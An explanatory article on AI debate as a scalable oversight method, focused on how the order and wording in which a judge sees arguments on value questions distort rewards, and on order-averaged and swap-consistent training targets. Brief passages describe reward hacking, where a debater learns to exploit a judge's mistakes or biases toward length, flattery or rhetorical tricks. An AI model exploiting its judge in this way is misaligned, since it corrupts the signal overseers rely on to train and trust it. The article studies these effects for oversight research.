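# Order-invariant training targets for AI debate on value questions

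## How a debate about values becomes a training signal

AI debate is a method for training AI models on questions that people find hard to judge unaided. Two models argue for opposite answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and a training algorithm uses the result to adjust the models. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped it would let a judge supervise systems more capable than the judge, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's lies.

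Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems and reading-comprehension tests. Value questions, which ask what is good, right or preferable, have no answer key, and the judge's verdict can depend on which side the judge read first or on the question's wording. An order-invariant training target is a rule for turning verdicts into a reward that doesn't depend on the reading order. One candidate averages the verdicts from both orders. Another counts a verdict only if the judge reaches it in both orders.

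### From question to reward

Suppose the question is whether a city should ban cars from its centre. In the original game, both debaters see the question and each chooses an answer, possibly the same one. Later experiments usually assign the answers, so one debater, Alice, must argue for the ban and the other, Bob, against it.

The debaters argue over a fixed number of rounds, in one of two formats defined in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In simultaneous debate, both sides write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In sequential debate, the later speaker also sees what the earlier speaker has just written. Both formats produce a transcript of the speeches. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three simultaneous rounds and limited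 each speech to 150 words, partly because judge models tend to favour the side that writes more. Its debaters could reason in private before speaking, and the judge never saw that reasoning.

The judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict. The judge may be a person, but people are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Recent training experiments use a judge model throughout, usually one weaker than the debaters.

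Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how verdicts become reward. They ask the judge model for eight independent votes on the same transcript. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob receives 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, so neither debater can gain except at the other's expense. (In their experiment Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises the solution, but the same arithmetic would serve for the car ban.)

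Kenton, Janzer and colleagues train the debater with reinforcement learning and keep the judge model fixed. The debater produces many speeches, and the algorithm adjusts the debater's parameters to make speeches that received higher rewards more probable. A single model plays both roles, so each batch of training data contains its turns as both Alice and Bob.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, took a different route, which makes the link from verdict to update easier to see. They generate two alternative speeches, y0 and y1, for the same side at the same point in a debate. The reward r of each is the confidence the judge is expected to have in that side once the debate has run its course. They convert the two rewards into a target probability:

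P(y0 preferred to y1) = σ(γ·r(y0) − γ·r(y1))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and γ is a constant that sets how much a given difference in reward matters. Training then moves the model's relative preference between the speeches towards P. Suppose a speech by Alice about air quality leaves the judge 70% confident in the ban, and a speech about noise leaves the judge 50% confident. The model shifts towards the air-quality speech, and a wider gap would make the target preference stronger. If the judge had read the air-quality speech in first position and the noise speech in second, part of the 20-point difference might be due to position, but the update would still credit it to the speech. Arnesen and colleagues randomise the order in which the judge sees the debaters.

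What a model learns from debate also depends on who picks the answers. If sides are assigned, the model is rewarded for arguing well for whatever it has to defend. For it to learn which answer to give, the debaters need some choice, as they have in the original game or in the "open debate" of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, where one debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it. Irving and colleagues note that after training, one can take the model's stated answer without running the debate. A city council that consulted such a model about cars would get a recommendation shaped partly by the verdicts given in training.

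### When there is no answer key

Researchers can check a judge's verdict on a mathematics problem against a reference answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept the reference answers out of debate training and used them to watch for reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. If the judge's votes match the reference answers less often while the reward stays steady or rises, the researchers can see that something has gone wrong.

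Nobody can run that check on the car ban. A judge could look up the factual parts, such as pollution readings or bus times, but no reference answer exists for how to weigh cleaner air against a longer journey for someone who cannot walk far. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, staged debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, where neither the debaters nor the judge had a ground truth. They could count how often each side won, but not how often the judge was right. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the format of a discussion can also shape its outcome when models jointly assign blame in everyday moral conflicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues caution that their results on mathematics may not carry over to value judgments, where a judge model may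 find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

The rule that turns verdicts into reward therefore becomes part of the definition of what the model is supposed to do. In mathematics, a bad rule eventually leads to wrong answers. On the car question, one rule could produce a model that recommends the ban and another a model that opposes it, and no test set would show which had failed. Irving and Askell (2019) make the general point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that each alignment method is both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of being aligned.

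They argue that people's direct answers to questions about their values are unreliable because people are biased, lack relevant knowledge and have limited capacity to think things through. They define the goal as the answer a person would give after getting help to avoid those biases, all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. For the car ban, the goal would be the verdict of a resident who has absorbed every traffic study, knows that people tend to favor familiar arrangements and has thought for as long as it takes. Debate is meant to get near that verdict with less time and study, by having the debaters supply the missing facts and point out the biases.

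In the same article, Irving and Askell doubted their own definition, writing that it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. They cited Sugden's remark that a human being is not a rational agent wrapped in an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors may leave no determinate answer, or the answer may depend on which errors one removes first. They also expected some disagreements between people and between cultures to persist at equilibrium, and recommended inaction or further deliberation in those cases. They still considered debate applicable because arguing to convince a judge makes sense even when the judge relies on intuition and emotion.

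Despite its problems, the definition gives a reason to care about order. If the fully informed resident has a settled view on cars, it presumably would not change because Bob's case came before Alice's. So when a real judge's verdict does change with the order, one of the two verdicts must differ from that view. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily right, since one who always picks the longer speech gives the same verdict in either order and may be wrong every time. It is also disputed whether more reflection would free people from order effects at all.

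### Four kinds of order, and frames

Display order is the order in which the two sides appear on the judge's page. In a simultaneous debate, one can change it afterward by printing Bob's speeches above Alice's in every round. Khan and colleagues did this for each debate they gave to a judge model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used the same design and found that display order alone could sway judge models.

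Speaking order is who spoke first and who spoke last while the debate was being written. It arises in sequential debate, where the later speaker can answer the opponent's newest point and has a last word that nobody rebuts. Carro and colleagues explain that reprinting the transcript cannot reverse this order, because Bob's speeches respond to Alice's and the transcript would be incoherent with Bob's on top. Reversing it requires generating a new debate with new arguments, so any change in the verdict may come from the arguments. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which side speaks first can affect human judges too. Irving and colleagues foresaw a first-mover advantage or disadvantage and listed remedies. The debaters could write simultaneously, or they could hold two debates with opposite speaking orders and let the judge compare them. If the judge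 gave scores, one side could also receive a fixed bonus, as the second player does in the board game Go.

Argument order is the sequence of points within the case. A debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. Alice opens with air quality, Bob replies that delivery vans need access, and the remaining rounds are about vans. If Alice had opened with road deaths, the judge might never have heard about vans. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is evidence about the whole tree because strong debaters choose the path that matters. Swapping which side is printed first doesn't change which points each side makes or the order it makes them in.

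Question order is the order in which a judge decides separate debates. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people saw moral scenarios affected their judgments, and that among professional philosophers it also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. A judge who has just decided a debate about childhood asthma may come to the car ban in a different mood from one who has just decided a debate about failing shops. To address this, one would have to shuffle the questions, since reversing the sides within the car debate doesn't change which debate came before it.

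The targets proposed so far address display order, and also speaking order when someone generates the reversed debate. Unless noted otherwise, "order" below means which side the judge sees first.

A frame is the wording, default or point of comparison used to put a question whose options stay the same. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) treats framing and order as separate influences on judgment, and a target can remove one and leave the other. "Should the city ban cars from its centre?" and "Should the city allow cars in its centre?" offer the same two outcomes. Survey researchers have known since 1941 that respondents to such pairs are more willing to say "no, do not forbid" than "yes, allow". *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* attributes this asymmetry to how people translate similar attitudes into the available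 answers. Describing the car-free centre as the existing plan, from which the council might depart, changes the default and so gives another frame. Adding an exemption for residents would change an option and so pose a new question. Since Alice's answer is "yes" under the "ban" wording and "no" under the "allow" wording, anyone who compares verdicts across frames has to record them by outcome, as a win for the car-free centre or for the centre with cars.

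One order combined with one frame makes a presentation. Two orders and two wordings give four presentations of the car debate.

### The two candidate targets

With the frame held fixed, p1 is the probability that Alice's side, the ban, wins when the judge sees it first, and p2 is the probability that it wins when the judge sees it second. We can estimate both by sampling repeated votes on each order from a judge model, or by showing each order to a different group of people. The order gap is p1 − p2, so a positive gap means that going first helps. For example, if the ban wins 70% of the time when it goes first and 40% when it goes second, the order gap is 0.3. Bob's side then wins 60% of the time when it goes first and 30% when it goes second, which gives the same gap. The order gap is therefore a property of the judge and the debate together, and it is the same whichever side we calculate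 it for.

Reversing the order of the speeches is easy to confuse with another swap, in which the two debaters trade answers. Khan and colleagues make that swap and average the results, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Averaging helps to show which debater is more persuasive. When the order is reversed, the speeches for the ban still defend the ban, and only when the judge sees them changes.

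The order-averaged target is a side's win rate averaged over a stated set of presentations. With two orders and one frame, it is halfway between p1 and p2, so 0.55 for the ban and 0.45 for the other side. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting position bias in judge models, defines an order-averaged probability the same way. One can compute the target by judging every debate in both orders, or judge each debate once in a random order and rely on the orders to balance out over many debates.

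The swap-consistent target counts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this rule, alongside random placement, for comparing chatbot answers. Under its version, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and otherwise the result is a tie. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) sorts its comparisons into "order-stable" and "order-sensitive" and reports the order-sensitive ones separately. If the two verdicts on the car debate name different winners, the pair is a flip. Coverage is the share of debates that do not flip and therefore count.

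The two targets differ in how they treat a judge who always picks whichever side comes first. For that judge p1 is 1 and p2 is 0, so the order-averaged target gives the ban 0.5. It gives the same value for a judge who is torn about cars and votes for the ban half the time in either order. Under the swap-consistent target, the first judge has zero coverage because every verdict flips when the order is swapped. The torn judge's two votes, if independent, agree about half the time, and each of those chance agreements counts as a verdict.

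## How much verdicts change when the order is reversed

The choice between the two targets matters only if verdicts depend on order, because a judge who reached the same verdict in either order would give every speech the same reward under both targets. In the experiments so far, the share of debates whose verdict changes when the order is reversed ranges from zero to at least 65%, and much of that variation comes from the choice of judge. The evidence is best for judge models on factual questions, and there is much less of it for human judges and for value questions.

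### The same debates in both orders

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests the effect of display order with simultaneous debates on 100 pairs of claims about science and technology. In one debate, one debater argues that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argues that it funded some exploratory research and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters for three rounds. Each judge model read each transcript once with the true side first and once with the false side first.

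In most runs, the researchers also told the judge model to hold a general belief about the topic, either correct (supersonic aircraft exist) or incorrect (nobody has managed to build a reliable one). They did this because the models already knew many of the answers, so there was little for a debate to correct.

| Judge model | Belief given beforehand | Right when true side is first | Right when true side is second | Share of debates that flip |
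|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | correct | 94.8% | 29.3% | 65.5–75.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | 67.7% | 27.3% | 40.4–95.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | correct | 86.5% | 53.5% | 33.0–60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 83.3% | 42.4% | 40.9–74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | correct | 89.6% | 58.6% | 31.0–51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | incorrect | 21.9% | 5.1% | 16.8–27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | correct | 90.9% | 96.0% | 5.1–13.1% |
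| Claude Sonnet 4 | incorrect | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.0–16.2% |

The paper reports accuracy in each order but not flip rates. The accuracies still limit what the flip rates can be. For Gemma with a correct belief, accuracy differs by 65.5 points between the two orders. Debates where Gemma names the same winner both times affect both accuracies equally, so the gap must come from flips, and at least 65.5% of debates flipped. Each flip also includes exactly one wrong verdict. Gemma was wrong in 5.2% of debates in one order and 70.7% in the other, so at most 75.9% flipped. (For a judge that is mostly wrong, the right verdicts set the upper limit in the same way.) Under the swap-consistent target, between 24.1% and 34.5% of these debates would count.

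All three small models favoured the side they read first. Before reading the debate, Gemma with a correct belief picked the true claim 77% of the time. After reading it, Gemma picked the true claim 94.8% of the time when the true side came first and 29.3% when it came second. A researcher who used only one order could have concluded either that debate greatly improves this judge's accuracy or that it seriously harms it. Llama and Qwen followed the same pattern, starting from about 81%. Gemma's average stated confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 in every condition, so discarding low-confidence verdicts would not have removed the flips.

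Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better when the true side came second, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper doesn't break down results by order for its other commercial judge models, but they were accurate enough that few debates could have flipped. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a correct belief, was right every time, so none of its debates flipped. Gemini 3 Flash, given no belief, was right in 96% of its verdicts, so at most about 8% of its debates could have flipped. The limit for GPT-5.2 is about 19%.

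These caps are limited evidence about value questions. Gemini 3 Flash already picked the true claim 93% of the time before any debate. A judge who knows the answer has a reason to ignore the order of the speeches, and nobody knows the answer to the car ban in that sense. Claude Sonnet 4 was also consistent when it was wrong. When the researchers gave it an incorrect belief, it flipped on at most 16% of debates but was wrong more than 90% of the time, because it held on to that belief.

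In the same paper, 92 human judges also read a debate and then chose between its two claims. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading to 57.6% afterwards. The paper doesn't break this result down by order. A breakdown would have been of little use, since with 46 people in each order, only a gap of about 20 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

### People judging detective stories

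A larger study with human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, does report results by order. Its 369 judges, recruited online, each read one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns through three stages (facts, accusations and rebuttals), so the second speaker always had the last word. Judges had to read the speeches in sequence and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

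Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments on debates without added rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The study's design doesn't support reading this 22-point difference as an effect of speaking order. The study used only four stories, each with a fixed order. The true side opened in two of them and replied in the other two. Because no story appeared in both orders, comparing the orders also means comparing two different pairs of stories. The paper nevertheless treats the balance as enough to estimate the effect of position without confounding.

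The pairs were not equally hard. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about a missing quarterback, 66% about a diamond necklace, 51% about a leprechaun's trophy and 29% about a missing briefcase. A questionnaire for the quarterback story and a judge's comment on the necklace story both place the innocent suspect on the second side, so the true side must have opened in the two easiest stories and replied in the two hardest. Even if order had no effect, choosing two of the four stories at random for the true side to open would pick the two easiest one time in six. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the order effect, but that calculation treats the 369 judges as the sample, when the relevant sample is the four stories.

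The judges' explanations suggest that the stories differed in more than speaking order. In the necklace story, 85% of judges who relied on physical evidence, chiefly heel marks in a carpet, were right, compared with 25% of those who relied on something else. In the two hard stories, hardly any judges cited physical evidence. Order may still have contributed, for instance if the opening side shaped what judges took to be the facts. Separating the two explanations would require generating each story's debate again with the other side opening.

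Their test of rhetorical tricks is sounder, because they tried each trick on both sides of every story. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated reference to the opening facts. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. The researchers kept only the rewritten debates that moved at least one of six judge models towards the side using the trick and none away from it, so the tricks might have less effect in ordinary debates.

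The 8.6 points measure the shift from a neutral midpoint. Moving a trick from one side to the other changes verdicts by twice as much, about 17 points, and that figure is the one comparable to the 22 points for order. If most of those 22 points came from order, speaking first would help a debater about as much as a trick designed to exploit the judge. The rewritten side also won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, but that comparison has the same problem, because the first speaker in each story always defended the same suspect.

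### Value questions with a separate judge

Carro and colleagues tested the effect of order in debates on 145 questions about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. Four models debated each other in every pairing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only judge.

In sequential debate, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in all six pairings except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the second speaker having an extra chance to attack and the last word. They may be right, but their procedure allows another explanation.

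Before each sequential debate, the opening model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with that model's own earlier answers. Openers often abandoned those answers and chose the side the described judge would prefer, leaving the other side to the second speaker. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality and was instructed to be objective. If it tends to agree with the debater models on moral questions, many second speakers were defending the side it already favored. Letting the other model open a second debate doesn't fix this, since whichever model opens also chooses the side.

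Carro and colleagues' other results make this a serious possibility. For each question, they calculated the share of the judge's verdicts that went to the more popular answer. This share averaged 85.9% for the 12 sequential verdicts on each question and 84.5% for the 24 simultaneous ones. A judge flipping a coin would have averaged about 61% and 58%, because even random votes rarely split evenly. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, mostly gave the same answer regardless of which models were debating or which spoke first, and the researchers suspect its prior beliefs played a large part.

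The simultaneous figure also gives an upper limit on the flip rate. Those 24 verdicts come from 12 debates, each shown in both orders. Every flip puts one verdict on the less popular answer, and that answer received 15.5% of all verdicts, so at most 31% of the debates can have flipped. The true figure may be much lower, because some verdicts for the less popular answer would have been the same in both orders. Even the upper limit is less than half of Gemma's minimum on factual questions. Evidently, not every judge model follows the order of the speeches on value questions.

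The selection of questions probably helped keep verdicts stable. Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions and dropped any that led one or more of the four debater models to change its answer when the question was paraphrased. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a student should search the internet for answers during an exam. The car ban is more divisive. A judge with no strong view on it has less reason to keep the same verdict when the order is reversed, so the rate for contested policy questions could exceed 31%.

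### When the debaters give the verdicts

Two other studies reversed the speaking order on political and moral questions without using a separate judge.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a model play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American. The three gave opening statements, argued for ten rounds and gave closing statements. Another model, Mistral 7B, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly each speaker agreed with a statement about the topic. The researchers tried all six speaking orders on abortion, climate change and gun violence.

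Order had a statistically significant effect on the ratings for all three topics. In the early rounds, all three speakers sounded more right-leaning when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning when the Democrat did. This difference had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. The paper gives p-values for this result but not the size of the shift, so it is hard to tell how large the early difference was.

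The opening speaker's influence may fade in longer debates because every argument gets heard, in which case adding rounds would be a simple remedy. It may also fade because the debaters drift towards the model's default opinion, even if nobody has weighed the arguments. In the same experiments, Republican speakers tended to move towards the Democrat's position whatever else happened, which Bandaru and colleagues attribute to biases in the underlying models. The ratings also describe what the debaters said, not how a judge would decide, and a judge reading the whole transcript would still have started with one side's opening statement.

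*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* comes closer to measuring verdicts. The study used the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame and gave the verdicts themselves, with five options that included blaming everyone or no one. They answered either in parallel or in sequence. In the sequential format, each later model saw the earlier verdicts and explanations.

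When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered in parallel, they agreed in the first round on 66% of dilemmas. They agreed on nearly 90% when Claude answered first, but only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. Evidently GPT-4.1 followed Claude's lead but not vice versa, although it is less clear why Claude agreed less often after seeing GPT-4.1's verdict than when they answered in parallel.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to estimate how much a verdict influenced later ones in the same round. For GPT-4.1, one earlier verdict multiplied the odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2. A 30% chance of blaming the poster would rise to about 80% if one other model had already done so. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, was slightly less likely to give a verdict it had just seen.

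GPT-4.1's susceptibility did not show in the parallel format, where it revised its first verdict in at most 3.1% of dilemmas. Testing only that format would have made it look like the steadiest of the three models. Order could also change a group's verdict. In three-way debates with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, over 70% of dilemmas ended with the verdict that the poster had done nothing wrong, but this effect disappeared when Claude moved to second place.

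This differs from the order of speeches in a debate, because the later models saw a verdict as well as an argument, so it is more relevant to panels of judges. If several judge models assess Alice and Bob's debate on cars and each can read the previous one's decision, the order of the judges may affect the reward even when the order of the speeches does not. Having the judges vote separately avoids this effect.

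### Changing the wording instead

None of these experiments varied the frame while keeping the debate the same. The evidence on frames comes mainly from moral psychology, where people judge short scenarios without hearing any debaters.

*Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, in which researchers described the same outcomes either positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. Where different people saw each version, the two groups' judgments differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out null ones. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, those effects would correspond to differences of roughly 20 and 9 percentage points.

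*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) reviews earlier experiments and gives a figure closer to a flip rate. It estimates that about four in five moral judgments would stay the same if the frame changed. Demaree-Cotton used this to argue that moral intuitions are more reliable than some philosophers had inferred from the mere existence of framing effects.

Both results are net changes. Suppose 55% of one group favour the car ban when the question describes cleaner air gained, and 45% of another group favour it when the question describes cleaner air forgone. At least 10% of people would answer differently under the other wording. The share could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the difference between groups, whereas a flip rate would count them all.

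These percentages may not apply directly to debate. Alice and Bob can each point out that the question's wording favours the other side, which nobody does for a participant reading a paragraph about lives saved. But they can also repeat the slanted wording in every speech. No experiment described here shows whether debate would, on balance, weaken or strengthen the wording's effect.

### What a better experiment would look like

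The direction of the order effect also varies, as its size does. Small judge models favoured the first side in simultaneous debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker in sequential ones, though that result may be an artefact of how the sides were chosen. People may have favoured the first speaker in the detective debates. These differences are a problem for the idea, borrowed from Go, of giving one side a fixed bonus. A bonus for speaking second would partly correct Gemma's verdicts but make Claude 3.5 Haiku's more lopsided. Anyone using a bonus would have to set it separately for each judge and format, and perhaps for each kind of question.

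Difficulty probably also matters, but researchers have mostly varied it by accident. The detective stories confound difficulty with speaking order, and the strongest judge models already knew most of the technology answers. The effect of debate length is equally uncertain. The fading effect in political debates suggests that more rounds might help, but testing that would require a separate judge to read short and long debates on the same questions in both orders.

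The most important gap is that none of these studies showed human judges the same debate on a value question in both orders, although this would not be technically difficult. Researchers could generate simultaneous debates on questions such as the car ban, print each transcript in both orders and randomly assign each reader to one version. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting an order gap of 10 points, they would need about 390 people in each order, or somewhat more because readers of the same debate are not fully independent. They would also need many questions, so that one unusually lopsided debate could not decide the result.

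Even this experiment would yield an order gap and not a flip rate. A judge model can read the reversed transcript with no memory of the first reading, but a person who has just decided in favour of the ban will remember doing so and may repeat the verdict to be consistent. Researchers can therefore measure p1 and p2 for human judges, but it is much harder to observe how many individual verdicts would stay the same if the order were reversed.

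## Averaging verdicts over presentation orders

The order-averaged target needs only p1 and p2, so researchers can compute it for human judges as well as for judge models. It is the probability that a side wins under a presentation drawn at random from a stated distribution:

T = w1·p1 + w2·p2

Here w1 and w2 are the weights of the two orders and sum to one. A target that also covers frames has one such term for each presentation. For the car ban, with p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.4 as before, equal weights give 0.55.

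The choice of weights can change which side wins. In this example, the ban averages above 50% only if the order that presents it first gets more than a third of the weight. Adding frames can also change the result. Suppose that when the question asks about allowing cars, the ban wins 60% of the time in one order and 30% in the other. Its average over all four presentations is then 50%, so it no longer leads.

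### Ways of balancing the orders

The method that takes the least compute is to judge each debate once, in a random order. Arnesen and colleagues do this in debate training, and *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomizes the order for every call to a judge model that ranks five responses. The car debate then earns Alice either 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the order. Her expected reward is 0.55, so the effect of order averages out over many debates, but it adds noise to each one. It averages out exactly only if the training rule uses the reward unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues pass the difference between two rewards through a logistic curve, and averaging after this step generally gives a different result from averaging before it.

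Another method is to balance the orders across a dataset, so that each side or model goes first equally often. This keeps order from biasing the dataset's totals, provided the debates in one order are as hard as those in the other. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* balanced its orders across only four stories, too few to assume equal difficulty. Order can also still bias the verdict in each individual debate. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how unbalanced orders can bias scores. In the chatbot comparisons it reanalyses, one model appeared second far more often than first, and another had the reverse imbalance. Judges slightly favoured the second position, so part of each model's score came from how often it appeared second. More comparisons with the same imbalance would not have removed this bias.

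Judging every debate in both orders produces two verdicts per debate, which can then be averaged. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used both orders when judge models compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, and the benchmark reports the average, 37.9%. Using only the first order would have suggested that people were the better editors. Repeated runs in the same order agreed closely, so repetition would not have revealed the order effect.

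The same limit applies to the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues average for each debate. If all eight judges of the car debate saw the ban first, their average would settle near 0.7, and adding more votes in that order would not change this. Collecting four votes in each order would give an average near 0.55 with the same number of calls to the judge. This option did not arise in the mathematics experiment, because Bob's criticism responds to Alice's solution and cannot sensibly come before it. In sequential debate, where later speakers can respond to earlier ones, averaging over speaking orders combines verdicts on two different debates.

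### The mean and the order residual

Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, split a score into a part that does not depend on order and a part that does. They studied language models that score several documents or responses in one prompt, but the arithmetic carries over to debate:

f(x, π) = μ(x) + δ(x, π)

Here x is the material under judgement, π is the order, and f is the score. μ is the average score over all orders, and the residual δ is the difference between the score in a particular order and μ. The residuals average to zero by definition. In the car debate, μ is 0.55, and δ is +0.15 when the ban comes first and −0.15 when it comes second. With two equally weighted orders, the size of each residual is always half the order gap.

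Residuals can matter a great deal when scores become training data. In one of Frohmann and colleagues' tests, an untrained scorer picked the best response from a set under ten random orders. On 65.4% of queries, the order decided whether its choice was right. (They also trained scorers to have smaller residuals.)

Averaging over orders removes the residual but not any error in the mean. In *Rotation Is Not Enough*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) prove that the expected squared error of a partly averaged score equals that of the full average plus whatever variation due to order remains. Suppose the car debate were about a fact, and Alice's side were true, so that the ideal score was 1. Judging once in a random order gives an expected squared error of 0.225, while averaging the scores from both orders reduces it to 0.2025. About nine-tenths of the error is therefore unrelated to order and remains after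 averaging.

An experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of leftover error. Judge models compared 30 answers in pairs to find the five best. The judges favoured answers padded with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses. Simply counting wins recovered 61% of the best answers, and so did a majority vote across both orders, because padding helped an answer in either position.

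### A model of the pull of going first

A simple model shows what the average measures. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means about 73%, and 3 means about 95%. Let s be the strength of Alice's case relative to Bob's, as this judge sees it, and let b be the pull of going first. Then

log-odds that Alice wins when first = s + b

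log-odds that Alice wins when second = s − b

*DIAL* uses this model for judges who compare chatbot answers. A negative b means the judge favours the second position. "Strength" here means everything except order that influences this judge's verdict, so it includes any bias the judge has toward long speeches or flattery.

When s is 0, Alice's chance of winning in first position equals her chance of losing in second, so her two win rates average one half. Raising s raises both win rates. Her average therefore exceeds one half exactly when s is positive, so under this model the side with the stronger case always has the higher average win rate.

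The size of the lead is less reliable. The following table keeps Alice's strength at s = 1 and varies the pull.

| Pull of going first (b) | Alice wins when first | Alice wins when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 0.52 |

As the pull grows, the average moves towards one half even though Alice's case has not changed. *DIAL* shows that the pull multiplies the lead over one half by exactly (1 − t²)/(1 − u²t²), where u = tanh(s/2) and t = tanh(b/2). For s = 1 and b = 2, this factor is 0.48, which cuts a lead of 0.23 to 0.11.

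Frohmann and colleagues describe the mean as the score that a scorer unaffected by order would give. In this model, that holds only when the pull is zero or the sides are equally strong. Removing the pull from a judge with s = 1 and b = 2 would raise Alice's win rate from the order-averaged 61% to 73%. The order-averaged target therefore summarises the biased judge's behaviour and does not predict how the same judge would behave without the bias.

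A pull of 2 is large but realistic. It would make a judge pick the first of two equal cases 88% of the time. Xu and colleagues fitted the same kind of position term to fifteen judge models and found values from −2.40 to +1.74. Among them, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no pull (+0.05). *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested the same model on pairs of summaries, found a strong preference for the second position. A correction estimated on one task may therefore be badly wrong on another, whereas averaging both orders needs no estimate of b.

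The shrinkage can change how the target ranks speeches when a judge's pull varies with what the debaters say. Suppose one of Alice's possible speeches gives s = 1 and b = 2, and another gives s = 0.6 and b = 0. Their order-averaged rewards are 0.61 and 0.65, so the target ranks the weaker case higher because the judge's response to it depends less on order.

Averaging also complicates questions with more than two answers. Suppose a city is choosing between a ban, a congestion charge and no change, and the judge scores the ban one log-odds unit above the charge and the charge one unit above no change. The ban's lead over no change should then be two units. With a pull of b = 2, the averaged win rates imply a lead of 0.45 for each step, which adds up to 0.90, but a lead of 1.05 for the ban over no change, so no single set of scores reproduces all three. *DIAL* proves that this mismatch occurs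 in general, though it is small when b is small.

### Averaging log-odds

Taking the average on the log-odds scale avoids the shrinkage. The pull enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

½[(s + b) + (s − b)] = s

For the judge in the third row of the table, the log-odds are 3 and −1. Their average is 1, which converts back to a probability of 73%. In the car example, with p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.4, averaging the log-odds gives 0.555, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.55. The choice of scale matters little for a pull of that size, but it matters a lot for larger ones.

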